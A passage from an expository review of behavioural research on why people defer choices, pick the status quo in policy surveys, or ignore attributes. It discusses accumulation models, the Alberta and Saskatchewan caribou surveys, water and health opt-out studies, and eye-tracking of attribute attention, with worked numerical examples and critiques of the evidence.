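A simplified example shows how an equally good rival can cause deferral. The example has no noise, preferences carry over in full from one moment to the next (d = 1), l is 0.05 and the threshold is 44. A Sony that gains 5 points a moment reaches the threshold in 9 moments when it is alone, 10 when it is next to an inferior player that gains 3 points a moment, and 12 when it is next to an equally good player, because a stronger rival slows it more. With a time limit of 11 moments in all three cases, the person buys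 the Sony when it is alone or next to the inferior player, but defers when the two players are equally good.

Bhatia and Mullett themselves keep the suppression between options very weak and rely more on attention. In their model people think most about the attributes that the available options have a lot of. The probability of thinking about attribute j is

w_j = (Σ_i x_ij + a_0) / Σ_k (Σ_i x_ik + a_0)

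where a larger a_0 makes attention more even. Suppose a_0 is zero and one option scores 7 on the first attribute and 3 on the second. A rival with 6.5 and 2.5 is worse on both. Together they have 13.5 points on the first attribute out of 19, so the person thinks about it 71% of the time, and the better option gains 5.8 points a moment on average. Against a rival with 2.5 and 6.5, attention splits evenly and the same option gains only 5. It gets to the threshold later, and the person is more likely to defer.

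Bhatia and Mullett's full model reproduces eight published findings about deferral, while a simpler version in which attention doesn't depend on the options reproduces four. The eight include the findings that people defer more when the options are close in value and when neither dominates. They don't include Dhar's finding that people are more willing to buy when a product is offered with an inferior rival than when it is offered alone, which the stripped-down example doesn't produce either. Some of the eight come from Dhar and Simonson, so reproducing them is weaker evidence for the model than it was in 2016.

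The model's predictions about time have better support. If people defer when they run out of time, they should mostly defer choices that would have taken them a long time. In a test of this, participants chose between two films as many as 200 times in quick succession, and sometimes they could also defer the choice and wait for a film they liked more (Medical Xpress, 2016). Bhatia and Mullett found a robust relationship between how long decisions took and how often people deferred them.

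This makes deferral weaker evidence that people have changed their decision rule. A logit model can't produce the CD-player results without an added term for waiting, and an analyst might conclude from them that people had started avoiding hard choices. But the accumulation model produces similar behaviour from someone who has no policy of avoidance and just hasn't finished deciding. The attention part of the model makes it less clear what counts as a change of rule, though. A person whose attention moves towards whichever attribute the options share follows the same procedure every time, but the weights in a logit model fitted to their answers would appear to change from one set of options to the next.

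In its simplest form, the model predicts that time pressure makes people defer more, because the time limit comes earlier and the threshold stays the same. But Dhar and Nowlis found that time pressure made people defer less when conflict was high. The model can fit this result if hurried people also lower their threshold. With a low enough threshold, however, it mimics the lexicographic rule, as in the model by Bockenholt et al.

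### When longer lists matter

In 2009 Jessup and colleagues, who first suggested the time limit, showed that it can also make people more likely to put off a choice as the number of options grows. Researchers have long disputed whether people really are less likely to choose from a large set than from a small one, an effect called choice overload.

Bhatia and Mullett summarise two meta-analyses that reached different conclusions. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd argued in 2010 that the number of options has no effect on aggregate. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman replied in 2015 that it might have no overall effect and still matter when the added options change how the options compare with one another. For example, adding a twentieth jam should make choosing easier if it is clearly the best, but might make it harder if it is only as good as the other nineteen.

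Other features of the set matter in their account too. Gourville and Soman found in 2005 that people defer more when each option offers something the others lack, such as one laptop with a better screen and another with a longer battery life, than when the options differ in amounts of the same thing. Dhar and Sherman found in 1996 that people defer more when the options share their good features and differ in their bad ones, because comparing them then draws attention to each one's flaws. So the number of options is a poor predictor of who will opt out. The evidence for some of these other features comes from the line of research that Evangelidis and colleagues have questioned.

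### When nothing on offer is good enough

A more ordinary reason to defer is that none of the options is attractive. In *Characterizing the Causes, Dynamics, and Consequences of Choice Deferral*, Su, Leng and Shenhav had 56 people rate 210 products and then make 80 or 100 choices among them, each of which they could make immediately or defer. People knew they would face any deferred choice again at the end, with the same products, so waiting wouldn't bring better options. Still, 45 of the 56 deferred some choices, about a fifth on average.

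People deferred more when the products were close in value and when their average value was low, and average value was the stronger predictor. Su and colleagues measured closeness using each participant's own ratings, which avoids the problem with Dhar's average ratings. Their result gives the near-tie effect some support that doesn't depend on the disputed experiments, though the sample was small.

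Neither pattern requires a new decision rule. Any model with fixed values predicts that people will opt out more often when the options are poor. It also predicts more opting out from near ties when the average value is held constant, because widening the gap between two options then means improving the better one. In a logit model with an opt-out worth 0, 16% of people opt out when two products are worth 1 each, and 11% do when they are worth 2 and 0. Only an experiment that keeps the best option fixed and varies the other can show that closeness itself makes people opt out, and results from such experiments have been hard to replicate.

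Su and colleagues also timed the deferrals. If people defer only when a time limit runs out, they should be slow to defer poor sets. If they judge the whole set against a standard, they should reject a very poor one quickly. Participants who were willing to defer did so faster for poor sets than for good ones, which supports the second explanation. When Su and colleagues asked people to pick the product they liked least, the pattern reversed and people deferred the good sets. The standard people use therefore seems to depend on their goal.

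Both accounts could be partly right. White and colleagues proposed a model in 2015 in which people defer either because the options are too poor or because no option stands out. In *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Choice Deferral*, Oberbauer, Su and colleagues are using eye-tracking to compare the two accounts. If deferral is an unfinished choice, people's eyes should move over the products as they do when people choose between them. If it is a judgment of the whole set, their eyes should move as they do when people rate the set.

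The clearest sign that people follow a rule for putting off choices involves importance rather than difficulty. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when this cost them money and brought no material benefit. The effect did not depend on how much the options conflicted, and it disappeared only when one option was clearly dominant. People may have learned that important decisions deserve time, and may apply this even when time doesn't help.

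Extra time didn't help in Su and colleagues' task either. When participants returned to choices they had deferred, they were less likely to pick the product they had originally rated highest, and their answers depended less on the difference in value between the products.

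## Do hard questions push survey respondents towards the status quo?

Shoppers can put off a choice until they have seen more products, but people answering a survey about public policy usually can't. Many of these surveys instead offer a status quo option, which keeps the present situation. Respondents can pick it to avoid a difficult trade-off, or because they have weighed the options and prefer things as they are.

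In *Complexity in choice experiments*, Boxall, Adamowicz and Moon (2009) tested whether people pick the status quo more often when questions are harder. They reanalysed two surveys about Canadian forests. In one, 519 people answered eight questions each about a threatened population of woodland caribou in Alberta. In the other, 192 people answered 16 questions each about forest management in Saskatchewan. Every question offered the current situation and two alternatives. In the Alberta survey, the current situation had 400 caribou. An alternative could have from 50 to 1,600, and could also change the wilderness area, forestry jobs, restrictions on recreation and the household's income tax.

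### A constant that grows with difficulty

Boxall and colleagues measured difficulty by counting the attributes that differed between the options. They classed an attribute as a single change when one of the three options had a different level from the other two, and as a multiple change when all three had different levels. They also recorded each question's place in the sequence, because respondents may get tired.

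In their model, the status quo has a constant on top of the utility of its attributes. The constant varies between respondents, and its average is

γ_1 + γ_2·S + γ_3·M + γ_4·T + γ_5·age + γ_6·education

where S is the number of single changes, M is the number of multiple changes and T is the question's place in the sequence. If difficulty doesn't affect the constant, γ_2, γ_3 and γ_4 are all zero. The estimates were positive in both surveys, though the effect of a multiple change in Saskatchewan was significant only at the 10% level.

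| Difference in the question | Alberta: constant | Alberta: odds of status quo | Saskatchewan: constant | Saskatchewan: odds of status quo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One more single change | +0.28 | +33% | +0.18 | +20% |
| One more multiple change | +0.21 | +23% | +0.17 | +19% |
| One question later | +0.12 | +13% | +0.02 | +2% |

Suppose an Albertan respondent would pick the status quo half the time. The model predicts 57% if the question has one more single change, and 70% if the same question comes eighth instead of first. In Saskatchewan, moving a question from first to sixteenth raises the predicted figure from 50% to only 58%.

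The shift towards the status quo looks like a change in how people decide. Extra noise is an unlikely cause, since it pulls the share choosing each of the three options towards a third. Lanz and Provins (2015), in *Using discrete choice experiments to regulate the provision of water services*, report that respondents in their survey chose the status quo about 60% of the time, and they describe the share in Boxall and colleagues' study as similar. If the status quo is already that popular, noise should make it less popular in hard questions, unless a large group of respondents choose it every time.

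Boxall and colleagues also tried to let the noise vary, but their model had trouble converging and they put little confidence in it. Its estimates suggested that noise changed with a question's place in the sequence but not significantly with the number of attribute changes. Preliminary checks suggested that the weights on the attributes stayed the same as complexity increased. If so, people who chose an alternative made the same trade-offs between caribou and taxes in hard questions as in easy ones.

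The original surveys were not designed to test the effects of difficulty, and the count of changes doesn't measure difficulty alone. If an attribute differs among the three options, at least one alternative changes it from the present situation, so the count also measures how many aspects of the present the alternatives would alter. People wary of sweeping change would choose the status quo more often as the count rose, even if they found every question easy. An attribute with three different levels should also be harder to weigh than one with two, but its estimated effect was slightly smaller in both surveys.

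A question's place in the sequence doesn't have this problem. But the status quo was always the first option listed, so tired respondents may have just ticked the first box. Boxall and colleagues suggest randomizing the status quo's position among the options to test this.

### What a caribou programme is worth

Governments use surveys like these to decide whether a programme is worth its cost, and the treatment of the status quo constant can reverse the answer. The value of a programme to a household is

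value = (utility of the changes in attributes − status quo constant) / weight on tax

Most studies leave the constant out. Boxall and colleagues calculated the annual value per household of a programme to increase caribou numbers, both with and without the constant.

| How the constant is treated | Alberta | Saskatchewan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Included in full | −$301 | −$132 |
| Left out | $94 | $119 |
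| Included, with the effects of complexity removed | $260 | $102 |
| Included, for a first question with one single change | $147 | $63 |
| Included, for a first question with as many single changes as the programme makes | −$15 | −$52 |

An Albertan household would pay $94 a year for the programme if the analyst leaves out the constant that measures preference for the present, but would need $301 a year to accept the programme if the constant is included. If the analyst removes only the part of the constant due to complexity, the household would pay $260. This is more than $94 because the rest of the constant is negative, so the model implies that Albertans would favour change for its own sake if the questions were simple enough.

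That implication is somewhat doubtful. The $260 is an extrapolation, because a question with no complexity would have options that didn't differ in any attribute, and nobody has ever answered one. It is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of $129. The difference between the last two rows is more informative. The Alberta programme changes three attributes, and going from one change to three lowers its value by $162, or about $81 for each extra change. A modest error in measuring the effect of complexity could therefore change whether the programme seems worthwhile.

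Boxall and colleagues don't claim to know which row is correct. A real referendum would also be somewhat complex, so an analyst predicting its result might not want to remove complexity at all.

### More options do not always mean more status quo choices

If difficulty pushes people towards the status quo, adding options should too, because it makes the question harder. But a longer list is also more likely to contain something a respondent likes, an effect called preference matching. Zhang and Adamowicz (2011), in *Unraveling the Choice Format Effect*, compared questions with two and three options, one of which was always the status quo. They concluded that the formats probably give different results because complexity makes people choose the status quo more often, while preference matching makes them choose it less often.

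Later researchers deliberately varied the design of the survey. *Complexity-induced Status Quo Effects in Discrete Choice Experiments for Environmental Valuation* compared 16 groups of respondents whose surveys differed in the number of questions, options, attributes and levels, and in the range of the levels. How often people chose the status quo, and how many always chose it, varied with the design. *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments* (Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2017) also varied five features of the design. People chose the status quo less often when there were more options, and more often when there were more questions, when the levels covered a wider range and when the alternatives were more similar. The effect of similarity suggests that near ties push people towards the status quo, but the study measured similarity by entropy, which doesn't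 isolate near ties.

Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, randomly assigned 1,827 residents of New South Wales to choose between the status quo and one, two or three plans for restoring a wetland. Respondents chose the status quo 47% of the time with one plan, 28% with two and 37% with three.

Any model with fixed values would predict the fall from 47% to 28%. The rise to 37% is harder to explain. If the plans were equally good in both groups, the rise violates regularity, as the CD-player results did. Noise alone would move the share towards a quarter. However, the plans varied from question to question, and those in the longer questions may have been less attractive on average. Respondents also disagreed more about the status quo when there were three plans. The standard deviation of the status quo constant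 was 4.7, compared with 2.9 in the other two groups. The longer questions may therefore have led more people to choose the status quo almost every time.

Weng and colleagues also repeated Boxall and colleagues' analysis of attribute changes, with mixed results. When there was one plan, more changes made people less likely to choose the status quo. When there were three, attributes that took several different levels made them more likely to choose it. With two plans, the format Boxall and colleagues studied, there was no significant effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in Alberta.

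A question's place in the sequence had a more consistent effect. In all three groups, each further question raised the odds of choosing the status quo by between 5% and 11%. However, Weng and colleagues point out that a 2011 study by Adamowicz and others found the opposite.

Restoring the wetland was worth an average of A$288 per household in the group shown one plan, A$263 in the group shown two and A$308 in the group shown three. These differences were not statistically significant, and Weng and colleagues conclude that the number of options may not matter much for policy. But their formula leaves out the status quo constant, so their estimates correspond to Boxall and colleagues' $94 and can't show whether the large swings in the caribou figures would occur here too. The estimates do suggest that people who saw more options traded the wetland against money at about the same rate as those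 who saw fewer.

Oehlmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that the design of the survey changed people's willingness to pay for individual attributes. Willingness to pay is the ratio of an attribute's weight to the weight on price, so neither noise nor a status quo constant should change it. Their study varied the design more widely, which may explain the disagreement.

### Reasons to keep things as they are

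Many people choose the status quo because they prefer it. It may also have good features that the survey doesn't mention, or people may value what they already have more than an equally good replacement (the endowment effect). Others choose it in protest, because they think the government or a company should pay, or because they don't believe that the promised improvements would happen.

These reasons have little to do with difficulty, but others do. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov found that people judge a bad outcome more harshly when it results from action than from inaction, which is called omission bias. A respondent who isn't sure which forest plan is better may keep the present one to avoid being responsible for a mistake, especially when a mistake is more likely. Respondents may also keep the present plan to save effort, or because they fall back on a belief that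 change is for the worse.

Any of these motives could produce a large status quo constant. How the constant varies with difficulty is more informative, but Boxall and colleagues' count of changes can't separate difficulty from a dislike of change. Lanz and Provins therefore tried to measure the motives directly.

They surveyed 1,517 customers of an English water company. Each customer answered 12 questions that offered the current service and two alternatives. The alternatives could make service better or worse and could lower bills, so the status quo was not always the cheapest option. Before these questions, customers reported whether they were happy with each of nine aspects of the service, such as the taste of tap water, and whether changes in each would affect their daily lives. Afterwards, they answered questions about protest and what they thought of the survey.

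Customers who were satisfied or unaffected tended to choose the status quo more often. The largest effect was among people who said that changes in the taste of tap water wouldn't affect them, who chose it 12 percentage points more often. People who doubted that higher bills would improve the service chose it 3 points more often, as did people who thought customers shouldn't have to pay. People who said they had too little information chose it 6 points more often. Finding the survey complicated made no significant difference, and people chose the status quo only about 1 point more often in the last question than in the first.

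Lanz and Provins conclude that most status quo choices reflect preferences. They support this with a simulation in which every customer is dissatisfied and affected, and both alternatives offer the largest possible improvements for free. The predicted share of status quo choices falls from 60% to 6.8%.

The simulation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it also makes the questions easy. An alternative that is better in every respect and costs nothing involves no trade-off, so even someone who always keeps the status quo when a choice is hard would accept it. The model also predicts individual choices poorly, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that would be 100% for perfect predictions) of 4.3%.

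The results were different for people who chose the status quo in all 12 questions. These customers made up 14% of the sample, almost twice the share who chose it in exactly 11, which suggests that some of them had settled on it without weighing each question. People who found the survey complicated were 6 percentage points more likely to be in this group. People who felt they had too little information were 10 percentage points more likely to be in it, although this second effect was significant only at the 10% level.

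Lanz and Provins conclude that these uniform answers come mainly from difficulty and lack of information, but "mainly" may be too strong. When they simulated customers who were unhappy with every aspect of the service and affected by all of them, the predicted size of the group fell from 14% to 4.2%, so satisfaction with the service also seems to matter a great deal.

Protest is also hard to separate from difficulty. Lanz and Provins classify a lack of information as a protest motive, but someone who couldn't work out the answer from what the survey provided was arguably having difficulty. They report that Meyerhoff and Liebe found in 2009 that protest helped to explain status quo choices, and that perceived complexity no longer mattered once the analysis accounted for protest. That conclusion depends on which complaints count as protest. Between 50% and 60% of respondents in Meyerhoff and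 Liebe's study chose the status quo every time, so the classification could affect how more than half the sample is treated.

Distrust also mattered in the Australian wetland survey. Respondents who thought the information was biased in favour of the wetland, about a third of the sample, had two to three times the odds of choosing the status quo. Respondents who said they found it hard to pick an option were not significantly more likely to choose the status quo. Poor understanding of the information had a large effect in two of the three groups, though only 1% or 2% of people reported it. But people who choose the status quo to save effort may not notice that they are doing so, or may not admit it.

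### Defaults that nobody prefers

Another way to rule out preference is to use a task in which the default has no value of its own. In 2010 Fleming, Thomas and Dolan reported that people accepted a default answer more often when a perceptual judgement was harder. A perceptual judgement has a right answer, so respondents have no reason to protest against a policy or prefer the status quo. Difficulty can therefore make a default more attractive without these motives, though the study doesn't show how much of the status quo's popularity in policy surveys is due to difficulty.

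In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) tested whether mental effort before a decision has a similar effect. A chatbot gave 756 people either a few simple yes-or-no questions or a task that required arithmetic and memory. It then asked them to make a hypothetical decision about a safety budget, an investment or a job. Some people saw one option described as the status quo, and others saw the other.

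After the simple task, 39% of people chose to spend 60% of the budget on car safety when that was the current policy, but only 10% did when the current policy was an equal split. That gap of 29 points rose to 37 after the hard task. The gap also grew for the investment choice, from −2 points to 10, and for the job choice, from 10 points to about 12.

Pilli and Nallur emphasise that the effect moved in the predicted direction all three times. But if there were no effect, three independent results would all do so by chance one time in eight, and each group had only about 40 people. The gap increased by about 7 points on average, with a standard error of about 8, so the results are consistent with either a moderate effect or none. The experiment also made the preceding task harder, rather than the decision itself, so it is a better test of tiredness than of difficult trade-offs.

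### Opting out of a health programme

Health surveys often offer people a treatment or programme that they could refuse in real life, so the equivalent of the status quo is an opt-out. In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014) asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes the same questions with and without an opt-out. The questions offered two lifestyle programmes that differed in diet and exercise plans, group size, expected weight loss and cost.

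When patients could opt out, they did so in 46% of choices on average. More than a fifth opted out every time. Patients with less education opted out more often, which Veldwijk and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the questions. But less educated patients may also have been less interested in the programmes or less able to afford them, since they cost €75 to €225 a year. Over half of all respondents had said beforehand that they probably or certainly wouldn't join any lifestyle programme, so much of the opting out must have reflected a real preference.

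The order of the questions provides better evidence, because it had nothing to do with the programmes. Some patients started with nine questions that included an opt-out, and others started with nine that forced them to choose. Those who started with the forced questions opted out less often later. Veldwijk and colleagues think these patients had learned how to make the trade-offs. In the Canadian and Australian surveys, people chose the status quo more often as they went on, which suggests fatigue. Both effects could be real, since answering more questions can give people practice and also tire them. People may learn to weigh the options only if they can't keep choosing the status quo.

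The opt-out also affected one of the three willingness-to-pay estimates that Veldwijk and colleagues compared. The amount patients would pay to have a general exercise plan instead of a flexible one fell from €44 a year without the opt-out to €19 with it. The estimate rose from €114 to €134 for individual consultations instead of groups of ten, and from €77 to €98 for an extra 10 kilograms of weight loss, but neither increase was statistically significant.

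Noise can't explain the difference for the exercise plan, but the difference needn't mean that anyone changed how they traded exercise plans against money. When patients can opt out, those who dislike both programmes no longer reveal which they dislike less, so the estimates depend more on patients who want to join. Removing the patients who always opted out did not notably change the results, but those who opted out only some of the time could still have affected whose preferences the estimates mostly reflect.

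## Do people ignore attributes when there is more to weigh?

Respondents who neither opt out nor keep the status quo can still make a hard question easier by ignoring some attributes. Researchers call this attribute non-attendance. If many respondents ignore the price, estimates of willingness to pay will be too high.

### The cost of a decision in mental steps

The usual explanation for such shortcuts is the effort-accuracy account, in which people pick a decision rule that strikes a good balance between the number of mental steps it takes and its chance of finding the best option. *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) uses a table of ratings for four job candidates to show how to count these steps.

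| | Leadership | Creativity | Experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Candidate A | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Candidate B | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Candidate C | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Candidate D | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Suppose reading, multiplying, adding and comparing each count as one step. To work out a weighted sum for one candidate, an employer reads three weights and three ratings, multiplies three times and adds twice, which makes 11 steps. Four candidates take 44 steps, and finding the highest total takes three comparisons, so the decision takes 47 steps. C wins with 66 points, ahead of D with 62, A with 60 and B with 44.

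An employer who uses the lexicographic rule reads the three weights and makes two comparisons to find that leadership has the largest. Reading the four leadership ratings and finding the highest takes another seven steps. This employer also picks C, after only 12 steps. If C's creativity rating were 4 instead of 6, D would have the highest total, but the lexicographic rule would still pick C.

With n options and m attributes, the weighted sum takes 4nm − 1 steps by this count, and the lexicographic rule takes 2(n + m − 1) if there are no ties. The first number grows much faster, so a shortcut saves people more steps when there are more options and attributes.

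Bettman and colleagues trained people to use six different decision rules to test whether the steps in a rule correspond to effort. The number of steps predicted both how long a decision took and how hard people said it was, when the researchers weighted each kind of step separately.

A shortcut also has to be accurate enough to be worth using. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) simulated ten rules on random problems with two, five or eight options and as many attributes. Accuracy was scored from 0% for choosing at random to 100% for a completed weighted sum. The table gives the results for three of the rules, in problems where one option could dominate another. The equal-weight rule adds up the ratings and ignores the weights.

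| Rule | Average steps | Accuracy, similar weights | Accuracy, uneven weights | Accuracy, uneven weights and at most 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 160 | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Equal weights | 85 | 89% | 67% | 55% |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 69% | 90% | 59% |

When some attributes matter much more than others, the lexicographic rule gets 90% of the benefit for less than half the work. With a limit of 50 steps, it does about twice as well as the weighted sum, because someone calculating weighted sums often reaches the limit before getting to all the options. Ignoring attributes can therefore be a sensible way to decide rather than a lapse of attention.

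### How people look things up

*Contingent Decision Behavior* (Payne, 1982) reviews early experiments on whether people switch decision rules. In one from 1976, Payne tracked which information people looked up and analysed what they said while they decided. They tended to weigh strengths against weaknesses when they had two options, but to eliminate options that failed to meet some standard when they had more. This change appeared in 17 of the 18 participants, and in 14 of 25 in a second experiment, which Payne ran with Braunstein in 1978.

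Payne (1976) and Olshavsky (1979) found no evidence that adding attributes changed the rules people used to decide, although Olshavsky's participants became more selective about which attributes they used. Similarly, Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest found that extra attributes did not significantly reduce accuracy.

The effort-accuracy account doesn't obviously predict this. In the job candidate example, a fifth candidate would add 12 steps to the weighted sum and a fourth attribute would add 16, while either would add only two steps to the lexicographic rule. If people switched rules only to save steps, extra attributes should have at least as much effect as extra options. Perhaps people are reluctant to switch because a rule that uses one attribute leaves out more of the information when there are more attributes. But without a measure of how people trade effort against accuracy, the account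 is compatible with either result. Peron (2007) makes a related criticism in *The Effects of Task Demands and Cognitive Resources on Information Acquisition*, that the account doesn't sufficiently distinguish a decision's complexity from its difficulty.

Olshavsky's result also shows that ignoring attributes is different from abandoning a compensatory rule. Someone who ignores three of eight attributes can still weigh the other five against one another.

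Payne and colleagues later recorded people's searches more precisely. Sixteen students at Duke University made 40 choices. Each choice was between four gambles with four possible outcomes each, and students could win up to $9.99. Boxes on a computer screen hid the four probabilities and 16 payouts. A box opened when the student moved the cursor onto it and closed when the cursor left, so the computer could record what the student looked at, in what order and for how long. For half the choices, students had only 15 seconds to decide.

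Without a time limit, students opened boxes 35 times per problem on average. With the limit, they opened them 17 times, so they usually left some of the 20 boxes unopened. They also spent less time on each look (0.49 seconds instead of 0.67) and a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome (40% instead of 37%).

To detect a change of rule, Payne and colleagues used an index of search order that is +1 if a student always moves between outcomes of the same gamble, as someone calculating a weighted sum might, and −1 if the student always compares different gambles on the same outcome. Under the time limit, the index fell from −0.22 to −0.28, which just missed significance at the 5% level. When ten other students had 25 seconds instead of 15, the index didn't change, although they also sped up. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under pressure first work faster, then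 become more selective, and change their rule only as a last resort, but this sequence is based on a comparison of two small experiments.

The relative size of the probabilities had a much larger effect. The index was −0.12 when the four outcomes were about equally likely and −0.37 when some were much more likely than others, which means students moved towards comparing the options attribute by attribute. Both kinds of problem showed the same amount of information, so students weren't reacting to having more to read. They made this shift in the problems where the lexicographic rule is more accurate, according to the simulation.

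### Tracking eyes in a survey

In *Lost in the crowd*, Spinks and Mortimer (2016) tested whether respondents in a discrete choice experiment overlook more attributes when a question contains more of them. Thirty-nine staff and research students at Monash University in Melbourne took part, but the eye-tracking data was good enough for only 32.

Each participant answered eight questions, four about treating insomnia and four about joint pain. In each question, they could choose a conventional medicine, a complementary medicine or neither. The shortest questions had three attributes: who recommended the product, its side effects and where it was available. Longer questions added the price and then a realistic product label with the dosage, cautions and warnings. The longest had eight attributes, including a statement about regulation and a traffic-light logo that summarised the main information.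 Half the participants started with the short questions and half with the long ones, so tiredness should not distort the comparison.

Spinks and Mortimer used an eye-tracker and counted an attribute as missed if a participant never looked at it for either medicine. The share of participants who looked at every attribute fell from nearly all to about half.

| Number of attributes | Joint pain: looked at all | Insomnia: looked at all |
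| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 63% | not asked |
| 6 | not asked | 56% |
| 8 | 53% | 50% |

They then estimated how the number of missed attributes depends on the number shown, k, after controlling for the health condition, the time of day and the participant's characteristics. The part of their formula that depends on k is

0.578k − 0.036k²

Going from three attributes to eight therefore adds about 0.9 missed attributes, and most of that increase occurs by six attributes. The squared term, which makes the curve level off, was significant only at the 10% level. Complexity predicted missed attributes better than anything else in the model, and the order of the questions made no significant difference.

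Longer questions have more attributes to miss, which could by itself raise the number missed, but this explains only part of the fall in the share of participants who looked at everything. In the questions with three attributes, 94% of participants looked at all three. If the chance of seeing any given attribute had stayed the same, about 84% would have seen all eight in the longest questions, but only 52% did.

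The attributes that were added later may also have been easier to overlook, so a fairer comparison uses the three attributes that appeared in every question. Spinks and Mortimer found that participants missed each of these just under 2% of the time on average when there were three or four attributes, and 7% of the time when there were five or more. With 32 participants, however, 7% is only about two people per question.

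The result doesn't show that the number of attributes made people miss more of them. The number missed jumped in the question with five attributes, but that question was also the first to include the product label, which changed the layout as well as the amount to read. After that, participants didn't miss the three original attributes more often as the questions got longer. The rate was 9% with five or six attributes and 5% with eight.

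Overlooking the price is a particular problem for estimates of willingness to pay. From the insomnia question with four attributes onwards, five questions included prices. In each of them, between 13% and 22% of participants looked at neither price, and many others looked at only one. In the question with six attributes, 44% didn't look at the price of the conventional medicine and 34% didn't look at the price of the complementary medicine. These figures include the 22% who looked at neither, so about a third of participants saw exactly one price. They may have used it to judge whether that medicine was affordable, but they couldn't have compared the two prices. If an attribute counts as seen when a participant looked at it for either medicine, the count understates how many people failed to make the comparison that a logit model assumes.

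### Asking, watching and inferring

Besides tracking respondents' eyes, researchers can ask them which attributes they used, or infer this from their choices. Veldwijk, Determann and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment*, asked 70 people to think aloud while answering four questions about either a rotavirus vaccine or prostate cancer screening. Each survey had five attributes. Most participants (66%) named at least three when explaining their decisions, but 16 of the 70 named fewer than three every time. People with less education and lower health literacy tended to name fewer.

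Veldwijk and colleagues treat anyone who named three or more attributes as having made complex trade-offs. A respondent who ignored two of the five could pass this test, and so could one who mentioned an attribute without letting it affect the decision. But people may also use attributes they don't mention.

People can also sincerely say that an attribute, such as warnings, is relevant in general and still not look at it in a particular question. Most of Spinks and Mortimer's participants said that all the attributes were potentially relevant, yet in the longest questions about half of them failed to look at one or more.

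Eye-tracking doesn't depend on participants' memory or honesty, but it can't show whether they used what they saw. People can also consider something without looking at it. In the prostate survey, 43% of participants read the option of having no screening aloud in the first question, but only 9% in the fourth. That option was the same each time, so they didn't need to read it again. This matters less for attributes whose levels change between questions, because respondents must look to learn the new level.

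The third method is to fit a model with several classes of respondent, some of which give zero weight to one or more attributes, and estimate how many people belong to each class. It needs no special equipment and works on data from old surveys. But it can only detect whether an attribute affected the choices, not whether the respondent read or thought about it. The three methods can therefore classify the same person differently.

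| What the respondent does | What they might report | What the eye-tracker records | What the model infers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads every price but decides on quality alone | Ignored price | Saw price | Ignored price |
| Always weighs price but cares about it only a little | Used price | Saw price | May have ignored price |
| Skips price only in long questions | Used price | Missed price in long questions | Used price, but with a low weight |

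### Ignoring an attribute or not caring much about it

Hess and colleagues raised an objection in 2013 based on the case in the second row of the table. A class with zero weight on price may include people who consider the price but care about it only a little.

A survey has little chance of distinguishing people who ignore an attribute from people who give it a small weight. Suppose two products differ only in price, by $1. Someone who ignores price picks the cheaper one 50% of the time. Under the logit formula, someone who gives each dollar a weight of 0.1 picks it 52.5% of the time. One person would have to answer about 1,600 such questions for this difference to reach two standard errors, and surveys usually ask each person fewer than 20.

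The distinction still matters for policy. If quality has a weight of 2 per point, the person with a price weight of 0.1 would pay $20 for an extra point. Someone who skipped the price because the question was too long might be willing to pay only $2, and would show this in a shorter survey. Treating the second person like the first would greatly exaggerate the value of quality.

One way to answer the objection is to let the weights vary continuously among people who use price. The model can then fit people who care only a little about price without putting them in the zero class. If the zero class shrinks, some of its members probably had low weights. Another way is to use larger price differences. If the products differed by $20 instead of $1, the person with a weight of 0.1 would pick the cheaper one 88% of the time, or about 14 times in 16 questions, while someone who ignored price would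 still pick it about eight times.

Eye-tracking doesn't settle the question, because a person who cares little about price has little reason to look at it. Spinks and Mortimer suggest that some people may need to read only an attribute's name to decide whether the details are worth their attention. They also report that allowing for non-attendance in a study by Lagarde changed the estimates of willingness to pay but not the model's predictions of behaviour. They think this could be because people are practised at seeking out information useful to them.

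Changing the length of the question is a better test. People's concern about side effects shouldn't depend on how many other attributes they see, so a low weight can't easily explain why they overlook side effects more often in longer questions. However, an added attribute such as a safety warning may make the separate information about side effects less useful, and people might skip it for that reason. Some of the attributes that Spinks and Mortimer added were of this kind.

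The test is also less reliable when researchers infer non-attendance from choices, because more noise can look like more non-attendance. If a longer question halves the scale, a person's price weight of 0.2 will look like 0.1, and the model may put them in the class with zero price weight even though they still use the price. To rule this out, the analyst has to check whether the other weights also halved, as they would if noise were responsible.

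### Habit or response to the question

Spinks and Mortimer calculated the proportion of attributes that each of their 32 participants looked at in each question. This proportion varied between questions for all but ten participants. For most participants, they therefore reject the assumption, made in some models of non-attendance, that each respondent ignores the same attributes throughout the survey.

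However, their measure can't show that the other 22 participants lacked fixed habits. Someone who always ignored only price would have looked at all of the attributes in questions without prices, three-quarters of them when there were four, and seven-eighths when there were eight. The measure would classify this person as inconsistent even though their habit never changed. The ten participants with no variation must have looked at every attribute, unless they looked at none, because no other proportion can be the same in questions with three, four and five attributes.

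Other evidence does suggest that people adjust their attention to the question. Spinks and Mortimer's participants missed the same three attributes more often in longer questions, which a fixed habit wouldn't produce. Payne and colleagues presented their problems in random order, and the same students searched differently depending on the probabilities and the time limit.

Some people may also habitually use only a few attributes. The 16 participants who always named fewer than three of the five attributes are the best candidates. However, they may have named different ones each time, and four questions are too few to establish a habit. An analyst who assumes fixed habits will probably misclassify people who skip an attribute only in long questions, because their other answers show that they care about it.

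### Making attributes easier to compare

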